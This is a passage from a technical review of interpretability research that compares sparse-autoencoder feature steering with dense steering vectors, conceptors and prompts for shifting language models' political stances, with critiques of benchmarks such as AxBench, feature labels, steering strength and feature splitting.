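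Neither method has a consistent advantage on refusals. In Llama, the feature-based vector caused more refusals than CAA when no argument was given and fewer when one was. The same multiplier may also steer the model more strongly with one vector than with the other, because the two can differ in length. A fair comparison would match the vectors' lengths or compare refusal rates at settings that produce the same number of conservative answers.

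Kabir and colleagues also placed the models' answers in a two-dimensional political space, using a method that political scientists developed for legislators' votes. Gemma's answers under liberal and conservative steering formed separate groups, while Llama's overlapped. This again suggests that the models differ, or at least that they respond differently to a given multiplier.

Kabir and colleagues counted any response without a choice as a refusal, so some of Llama's refusals may be attempts at balance. When steered, Llama may have given the same kind of answer in both studies, which Tam would describe as balanced and Kabir and colleagues would count as a refusal.

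The CAA results are also relevant to the conflict between Tam's two papers. A dense vector did not easily reverse Llama's stance when the model had to answer a question, so it is less likely that the probe succeeded just because it was dense. The comparison is loose because Kabir and colleagues steered layer 14 with a difference of averages, while Tam steered layer 18 with a trained probe.

### Why a left-right vector may have no matching feature

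Adding a vector for the difference between left and right moves the activation toward one side, and subtracting it moves the activation toward the other. An SAE feature's activation cannot be negative, so a single feature can represent only one side. A dictionary would therefore need at least two features to represent the contrast, and usually needs many more.

Take an invented dictionary in which Republican text activates a border security feature at 3 and Democratic text activates a voting rights feature at 2, with no other differences. The mean difference is then

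v = 3d(border security) − 2d(voting rights)

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* why running v through the SAE's encoder to find these two features would give a misleading result. SAE activations can't be negative, so the SAE can give border security a positive activation but can't represent the −2 for voting rights.

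The missing negative part can also activate an unrelated feature. Suppose the dictionary has an election fraud feature whose direction has a cosine of −0.8 with voting rights. Subtracting 2 units of voting rights then adds 1.6 units along the election fraud direction. The encoder's output could make the vector appear to promote election fraud, although neither party's text activated that feature.

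Mayne and colleagues found a real case of this in a CAA vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B Instruct. Feature 14004 fired strongly on the negative examples, and its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of feature 3517. The SAE gave the vector zero activation on feature 14004 and a positive activation on feature 3517, even though feature 3517 had rarely fired on either set of examples. Of the features that fired on the examples, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative ones, so the SAE could lose roughly half of the contrast between the two sets.

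They also identified a problem with the encoder's learned offsets, which cancel a large component that ordinary activations share whatever the text is about. A steering vector made by subtracting one set of activations from another lacks this component, but the encoder still applies the offsets. As a result, four of the five strongest features for the corrigibility vector were also among the five strongest for a vector of zeros. The top feature had an activation of 95.04 for the corrigibility vector and 89.06 for the zero vector. Making the steering vector longer does not restore the missing component.

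Their suggested solution is to run the positive and negative examples through the SAE separately, then subtract the feature activations. This keeps the inputs ordinary and allows negative differences, but it introduces two reconstruction errors instead of one. Kabir and colleagues used such differences to select features, but their feature analysis kept only the positive ones, which came from features that fired more on liberal answers.

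If their STA vector also used only those features, multiplying it by a negative number would push the model away from liberal features without adding any conservative ones. CAA would do both, because its vector contains the whole difference. A model pushed away from liberal answers could become vague or refuse to answer instead of becoming conservative. Adding a second STA vector, built from features that fire more on conservative answers, would show whether the lack of conservative features affected the results.

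Turning Tam's feature 19268 down to −6 moves the partisan score by 1.28, close to the 1.46 from turning feature 9036 up to 6. The shifts are similar in size, but the first intervention reduces progressive advocacy while the second increases criticism of Biden. Feature 19268 was also already at zero for the Instruct model on all 84 prompts. Turning it down from zero gives it a negative value, which never occurs when the dictionary represents text.

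Tam avoided the encoder problems by comparing the probe with each feature's decoder direction, which allows negative values. But these comparisons can count the same information more than once when features have similar directions. They also don't identify a unique combination of features that makes up the probe, because 32,768 features in 4,096 dimensions can combine in many ways to produce the same vector.

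### How to measure a change in politics

Dense vectors can also look more effective than they are if the measure counts political words instead of stances. In *Steering Towards Fairness*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) built vectors from opposing versions of statements in the Political Compass Test, a quiz with an economic and a social axis. They tested 7-billion-parameter models from DeepSeek and Mistral. Combining vectors from five layers reduced social bias by about 50% in English, but economic bias by less than 5%. Vectors from single layers reduced economic bias by up to about 30%.

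Much of the bias score comes from a count of listed words:

bias = (words from one side − words from the other) / all listed words

The economic list puts "capitalism" and "free market" on the right, and "redistribute" and "regulation" on the left. The sentence "I reject capitalism and the free market" would get the maximum right-wing score. An answer with none of the listed words would score zero, so steering that made a model vague would appear to remove its bias. Nadeem and colleagues averaged the count with a sentiment score, which doesn't identify the stance either. For Urdu answers, they did use a classifier that detects agreement and disagreement, which is closer to what is needed to test political steering.

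A more recent study compared whole answers. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, tested conceptors, which are filters that keep some directions in an activation and weaken others. To build one, they collect activations for text from both sides and measure how much the activations vary along each direction. A direction with variance r gets a gain of

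g = r / (r + λ)

where λ sets the strength of the filter. With λ = 1, a variance of 9 gives a gain of 0.9, and a variance of 0.1 gives about 0.09. A conceptor can keep many directions, whereas a mean difference has only one.

The researchers steered five Instruct models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. A judge, GPT-6-Luna, compared each steered answer with an unsteered one without knowing which was which, and a steered answer won if it expressed the target side more strongly. Ties did not count as wins. The table gives the average win rates for political text:

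| Method | Left (%) | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full conceptor | 40.2 | 32.5 |
| Conceptor with one direction | 41.3 | 34.8 |
| Adding the mean difference | 13.7 | 10.7 |
| Eight examples in the prompt | 45.8 | 63.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 75.8 | 67.9 |

Conceptors did much better than adding a mean difference, but a simple instruction did better than both. The conceptors' advantage does not seem to come from using more directions, since the one-direction version won slightly more often than the full one. It may come from filtering, which also weakens other parts of the activation. A win required only stronger expression, so the win rates don't show how often a model changed sides or whether its answer stayed coherent.

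The number of directions mattered more when Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues studied the activations themselves. They used tweets for and against abortion rights, atheism, action on climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton. For each topic, they took the 20 main directions from the other four and measured how much of the difference between supporters' and opponents' tweets those directions captured. The average was 57.7% for Llama and 48.5% for Gemma 2 9B. In all five models, it was lower than the equivalent figure for positive and negative reviews, which was 84.6% for Llama.

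Some of the missing part may be noise, especially for climate change, which had only 48 tweets. The rest suggests that much of the difference between the two sides is specific to each issue, which fits the topic-specific neurons that Zhang and colleagues found. A general left-right vector would miss these issue-specific differences. A set of SAE features for individual issues might capture them, but the study compared conceptors only with dense vectors and prompts.

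## General tests of feature labels and feature steering

Several studies have compared SAE features directly with dense vectors and prompts, but they steer models towards everyday subjects such as hair, dinosaurs or alcohol, not political stances. Their results are still relevant to political features because they use the same kinds of public dictionaries and labels, often with the same models. They suggest that a feature's label is a poor guide to what the feature will make a model write, and that steering improves when researchers choose features by something other than their labels.

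### AxBench

In January 2025, *AxBench* compared steering methods on the Instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It sampled 500 of Neuronpedia's feature labels for each of two layers in each model, and treated every label as a concept. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones. Methods such as the mean difference and the linear probe learned a direction from these 144 examples, while the SAE method used the feature that the label came from.

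Each method then steered the model while it answered ten everyday instructions. A language model gave the answers 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. In a separate detection test, the methods had to recognise passages that contained the concept. Some of the other passages were decoys that used a related word in a different sense.

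| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with that label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting did best by a wide margin, and the mean difference beat the SAE features by a smaller one. The last two rows are the most relevant to political content. Choosing features with labelled examples made them much better at detecting concepts but no better at steering, and the probe detected concepts very well but steered worse than the features. The high AUC of Tam's party probe therefore gives little reason to expect it to steer well. The mean difference from the same tweets could be a better steering vector, despite its lower AUC.

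A simple word count scored 0.914 on detection, so vocabulary was enough to recognise most of these concepts. A political feature could therefore do well on such a test by responding only to words that one side favours. The steering score doesn't distinguish between stances either. If the concept is "abortion", an answer for abortion rights and an answer against them should both score 2. A political version would need to score which side the answer takes, and should use arguments for the other side as decoys.

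*AxBench* also tests the label and the feature together. If a label is wrong, steering may work and still score zero, because the judge scores the output against the label. The other methods avoid this problem because they learn from examples of the concept the label describes. *AxBench* acknowledges that the SAE result partly reflects poor labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract ideas. Political stances are abstract, so their labels may well be worse than average.

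### Why a detector may not produce its subject

Arad and colleagues offered another explanation in May 2025, which is that many features detect a subject without being able to produce it. They gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that also appear in that list. For the output score, they steered the feature strongly while the model read "In my experience," and found the listed token that now ranked highest among the possible next tokens. With p for that token's probability, r for its rank and V for the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, they computed

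P = (1 − r/V) p

output score = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

If steering raises the probability of "hair" as the next word from almost zero to 0.8, the output score is about 0.8.

A feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of practically zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it enough, the model wrote "school" over and over. The feature seems to record that the current word is "primary", and later layers then predict what usually follows it. Amplifying a feature in a later layer, with an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0, made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess. Amplifying a feature that detects "pro-life" might likewise make a model write "movement" or "activists" without making it argue against abortion.

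In Gemma 2, high input scores were common in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were common in the last third. Features in between tended to score low on both. Tam and Kabir and colleagues steered political features at layers between 44% and 56% of the way through their models. If Llama resembles Gemma in this respect, few features at those layers would have high output scores.

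A low output score doesn't rule out an effect on stance, though. The score measures only whether the feature promotes its listed tokens immediately after a neutral phrase. Steering with a feature could make a model write an essay against abortion without making "unborn" a likely word after "In my experience,". Filtering political features by output score could therefore keep features that add partisan vocabulary and discard some that change the argument.

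### Whether better selection closes the gap

Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test on Gemma 2 9B Instruct and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The table compares their results with the scores *AxBench* reported for the same two layers.

| Method | Source | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, no filter | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
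| SAE features, filtered | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Mean difference | *AxBench* | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | *AxBench* | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompt | *AxBench* | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as nearly threefold, but part of it was present before they applied the filter. At layer 31, the unfiltered score was already 0.387, compared with 0.140 in the original benchmark. They suggest that they may have drawn different instructions or that the judge may be unstable. If so, rerunning the mean difference and ReFT-r1 might also have raised their scores, which Arad and colleagues took from the earlier paper.

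The filtered average also covers only the features that passed, while the baseline averages cover every concept. Concepts with a strong output feature may be easier for every method, so a fair comparison would test the baselines on the same subset. The filter is useful when someone can choose among several features for a subject, but it helps less when the goal is to change answers about abortion, for example, and none of the abortion features passes.

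In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the feature labels with tags that people had given their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, including one on politics. A feature predicted a tag if it fired on more than a certain share of a post's tokens, and they matched features to tags by the accuracy of these predictions. They also required a minimum output score and at least 50 posts per tag, and kept the 50 best matches.

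In Gemma 2 9B Instruct, features from several forums scored close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that had reached about 0.6 in *AxBench*. Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. This suggests that better matches between features and labels, rather than the filter Arad and colleagues proposed, explain much of the result.

This comparison is also uneven, because the LoRA score came from different concepts and Jørgensen and Hansen kept only common tags with a well-matched feature. Prompts also did better with the new labels than with Neuronpedia's, which suggests the new concepts were easier. Prompting, the only baseline the researchers ran on their own labels, still had the higher overall score. SAE features can clearly steer better than *AxBench* reported, but neither reply shows they beat a mean difference on the same concepts.

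A Stack Exchange tag names a post's topic, so this method finds topic features even on the politics forum. Researchers could adapt it by replacing the tags with labels for the side a text takes on one issue. A published example shows why the labels would need to cover both topic and stance. With an alcohol feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added that excessive drinking is harmful. The judge gave the answer full marks for the concept, although the label "alcohol" does not mention a warning. An abortion feature could introduce a stance in the same way and still appear to be purely a topic feature.

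Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct well with features from *Llama Scope*, even on ordinary topics. Kabir and colleagues used a dictionary from the same collection, so Llama's weak response to their political features may have little to do with politics. But the dictionary can't be the whole explanation, because the dense vector Kabir and colleagues used, which doesn't depend on a dictionary, also did not shift Llama's answers easily.

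### Calibrating the strength

A comparison between methods also depends on how strongly each one steers. In *AxBench*, stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions. In the earlier layers, the score for how well the concept appeared in the output rose with steering strength at first, then fell. A fair comparison therefore requires finding the best strength for each method separately.

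Jørgensen and Hansen say that *AxBench* used one strength for all features, but *AxBench* describes choosing a strength separately for every concept and method. The two studies actually differ in how much data they used to choose it. *AxBench* chose among 14 strengths using five instructions and tested the chosen strength on another five. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions, repeatedly choosing a strength on 15 of them and testing it on the other five. With only five instructions to choose on, the strength with the best average out of 14 may have come first by luck and then do worse on the test.

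Choosing the political steering strength that produces the largest shift to one side would reward overshooting. A better test would set a minimum for coherence and instruction-following, choose the strength using some issues, and measure the shift on others.

The same steering strength can be a small change in one model and a large one in another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that the activation vectors at the layers they steered had an average length of about 1,577 in Qwen3 1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A steering vector of length 10 is less than 1% of the average activation length in Qwen but almost 30% in Llama.

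The Llama average of 35, measured at layer 19, also helps to interpret Tam's experiments, which steered layer 18. A push of 6 along a political feature would be about 17% of that length. Tam's probe reversed the model's stance on Medicare for All with a push of 15%. The average may overstate the length of a typical activation, since activations in Qwen averaged only 840 on answer tokens, about half the figure for prompts. If Llama is similar, the feature push was about a third of the activation. Either way, Tam's feature steering was probably not weaker than the probe steering on Medicare, and the direction of the push or the prompt format more likely explains the different results.

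### The steering grid

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering that one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call this a single cell of a larger grid. One axis of the grid is the steering strength, and the other is what is steered, which can be one feature, several features together or a random direction.

**Different strengths.** One Qwen feature fires on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so its label is "AI self-disclaimer". The researchers steered it while asking the model about its identity, with 96 answers at each strength:

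| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Turning up a feature for disclaimers removed the disclaimers. At a steering strength of 500, the model wrote about contemplation and introspection instead, but most of that text was repetitive. Only 12 of the 96 answers passed a strict test for repetition, compared with 89 without steering.

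A feature in Gemma 2 2B with a similar label gave a cleaner result. At a strength of −200, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, while the share using a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. The text was about as varied as normal. But this steering subtracted the feature's direction, which can push a feature below zero. The "we" voice may therefore belong to other features that point the opposite way, rather than be a second meaning of this one.

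Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen checked 50 Qwen features and found no further clean case, so it isn't known how common such switches are. Even a few would matter for politics, because a feature for progressive advocacy might produce advocacy at one strength and a different voice at another. Comparing only the two ends of the range would miss this change, so experiments should measure the stance of the answers at every strength.

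The researchers then suppressed three Qwen features together, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them at −500 left a recipe for tomato soup intact. When all three were suppressed, the answer kept the layout of a recipe but was filled with codes, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". Such codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, but in none of 360 answers when the researchers suppressed five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the combined push. Suppressing those other sets did cause other damage, and up to 54.2% of their answers broke down.

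Suppressing three features together has a larger effect partly because the combined push is larger. Three equal pushes at right angles add up to one about 1.7 times as long. On Llama, suppressing three features at −10 broke 20.8% of answers to everyday requests, while suppressing one at −10 broke none. A single-feature push as long as the joint one broke 12.5% and reduced the text's variety as much as the joint push did. With 24 answers in each group, the difference between 20.8% and 12.5% could easily be chance.

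These results make it harder to attribute the effects of Kabir and colleagues' ablation of 71 Gemma features to the features' political content. Their ablation set features to zero, which is milder than pushing them to −500, but it changed 71 features rather than three. The five matched sets are a small example of the control that the political experiment lacked. They also show that suppressing features with no known connection to one another can damage unrelated answers.

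Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also steered Qwen along 50 random directions, at a strength that distorted the activations about as much as the joint suppression did. Only 6 of 2,400 answers contained the codes. Steering Llama along random directions at the strength used for suppression broke none of 120 answers, and the text kept 90% of its normal variety.

Steering with feature directions therefore does more damage than steering with random directions of the same size, whatever the features are about. For political steering, random directions are a useful first control, but non-political features at the same strength are a stricter one.

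Coherence checks can make political steering look more successful than it is. The usual checks look for very short answers or the same word many times in a row. Some steered text passed them with only a third of its normal variety. A model that keeps repeating a party's slogans could also pass, and get a very high partisan score.

### How one abortion feature could become two

Labels also depend on the size of the dictionary, because a larger one can divide a feature into several narrower ones, as happened with Claude 3 Sonnet's San Francisco feature. This effect is called feature splitting. An invented example shows how a split could turn a topic into two stances. Let t be a direction for abortion as a topic, with length 4, and let s be a direction for support of abortion rights, with length 3, at right angles to t. The activations are then

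text for abortion rights: t + s

text against abortion rights: t − s

A small dictionary might have room for only one abortion feature. The best direction for that feature is t, so it fires equally on both sides and leaves a reconstruction error of 3² = 9 on every token, which is where the stance remains.

A larger dictionary could remove the error in two ways. It could keep t and add separate features for s and −s, since a feature's activation can't be negative. Each text would activate two features, with a total L1 penalty of 4 + 3 = 7. Or it could replace t with one feature for t + s and another for t − s. Each text would activate only one feature, with a penalty of √(4² + 3²) = 5. The second solution is sparser and uses fewer features, so training would favour separate pro and anti features over a topic feature with a stance added.

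Turning up the pro feature would add the topic, t, as well as the stance, s, so it might make a model bring up abortion in a recipe. Turning up the pro feature and turning down the anti feature by the same amount would leave only 2s, twice the stance. A dense vector computed from opposite answers is also meant to capture the stance alone, which may be one reason why dense vectors and single features behave differently.

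The feature could just as easily split by type of text as by stance. Suppose that legal news and medical advice about abortion differ from the average by 5 in opposite directions. Splitting the feature by type of text would remove an error of 25 per token, while splitting it by stance would remove only 9. A dictionary could therefore have a dozen abortion features without any that represent a stance.

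The training text also affects which differences an SAE represents with separate features. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, tried several combinations of training data for an SAE on Llama 3 8B and found that a collection of chatbot conversations gave the most effective features for chat (*understanding and steering llama 3*). An SAE trained on political debate might similarly separate stances that a general one combines.

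Splitting can also leave gaps in what a feature detects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite earlier work that found a feature can fail to fire on some of the text its label describes. A general abortion feature might not fire on a pro-life sermon because a narrower feature already accounts for the topic. Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries of very different sizes, so researchers could run the same pairs of opposing sentences through several of them to see whether stance features appear.

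### The return to neurons

One argument for SAEs is that single neurons are too hard to interpret because many of them respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the standard version of this argument, using the example of a neuron in an image model that fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence and could study neurons directly. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Chris Potts, one of the researchers behind *AxBench*, told the magazine it was little more than a hunch.

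Other work gives the idea some support. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons in a model's feed-forward layers are as sparse a basis as SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons steer open models about as well as trained methods do but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

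A model can be hard to interpret even if its individual neurons are easy to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest.

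Neurons would have a clear advantage for political research because they belong to the model itself, so an abortion neuron can't split when someone trains a larger dictionary or chooses different text. This makes the political neurons that Zhang and colleagues found in fine-tuned models worth examining one at a time. But labels for neurons have the same weakness as labels for features. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention John. A neuron that added "Republican" for both the American party and Irish republicans would be just as easy to interpret from its output, but it wouldn't indicate a stance.
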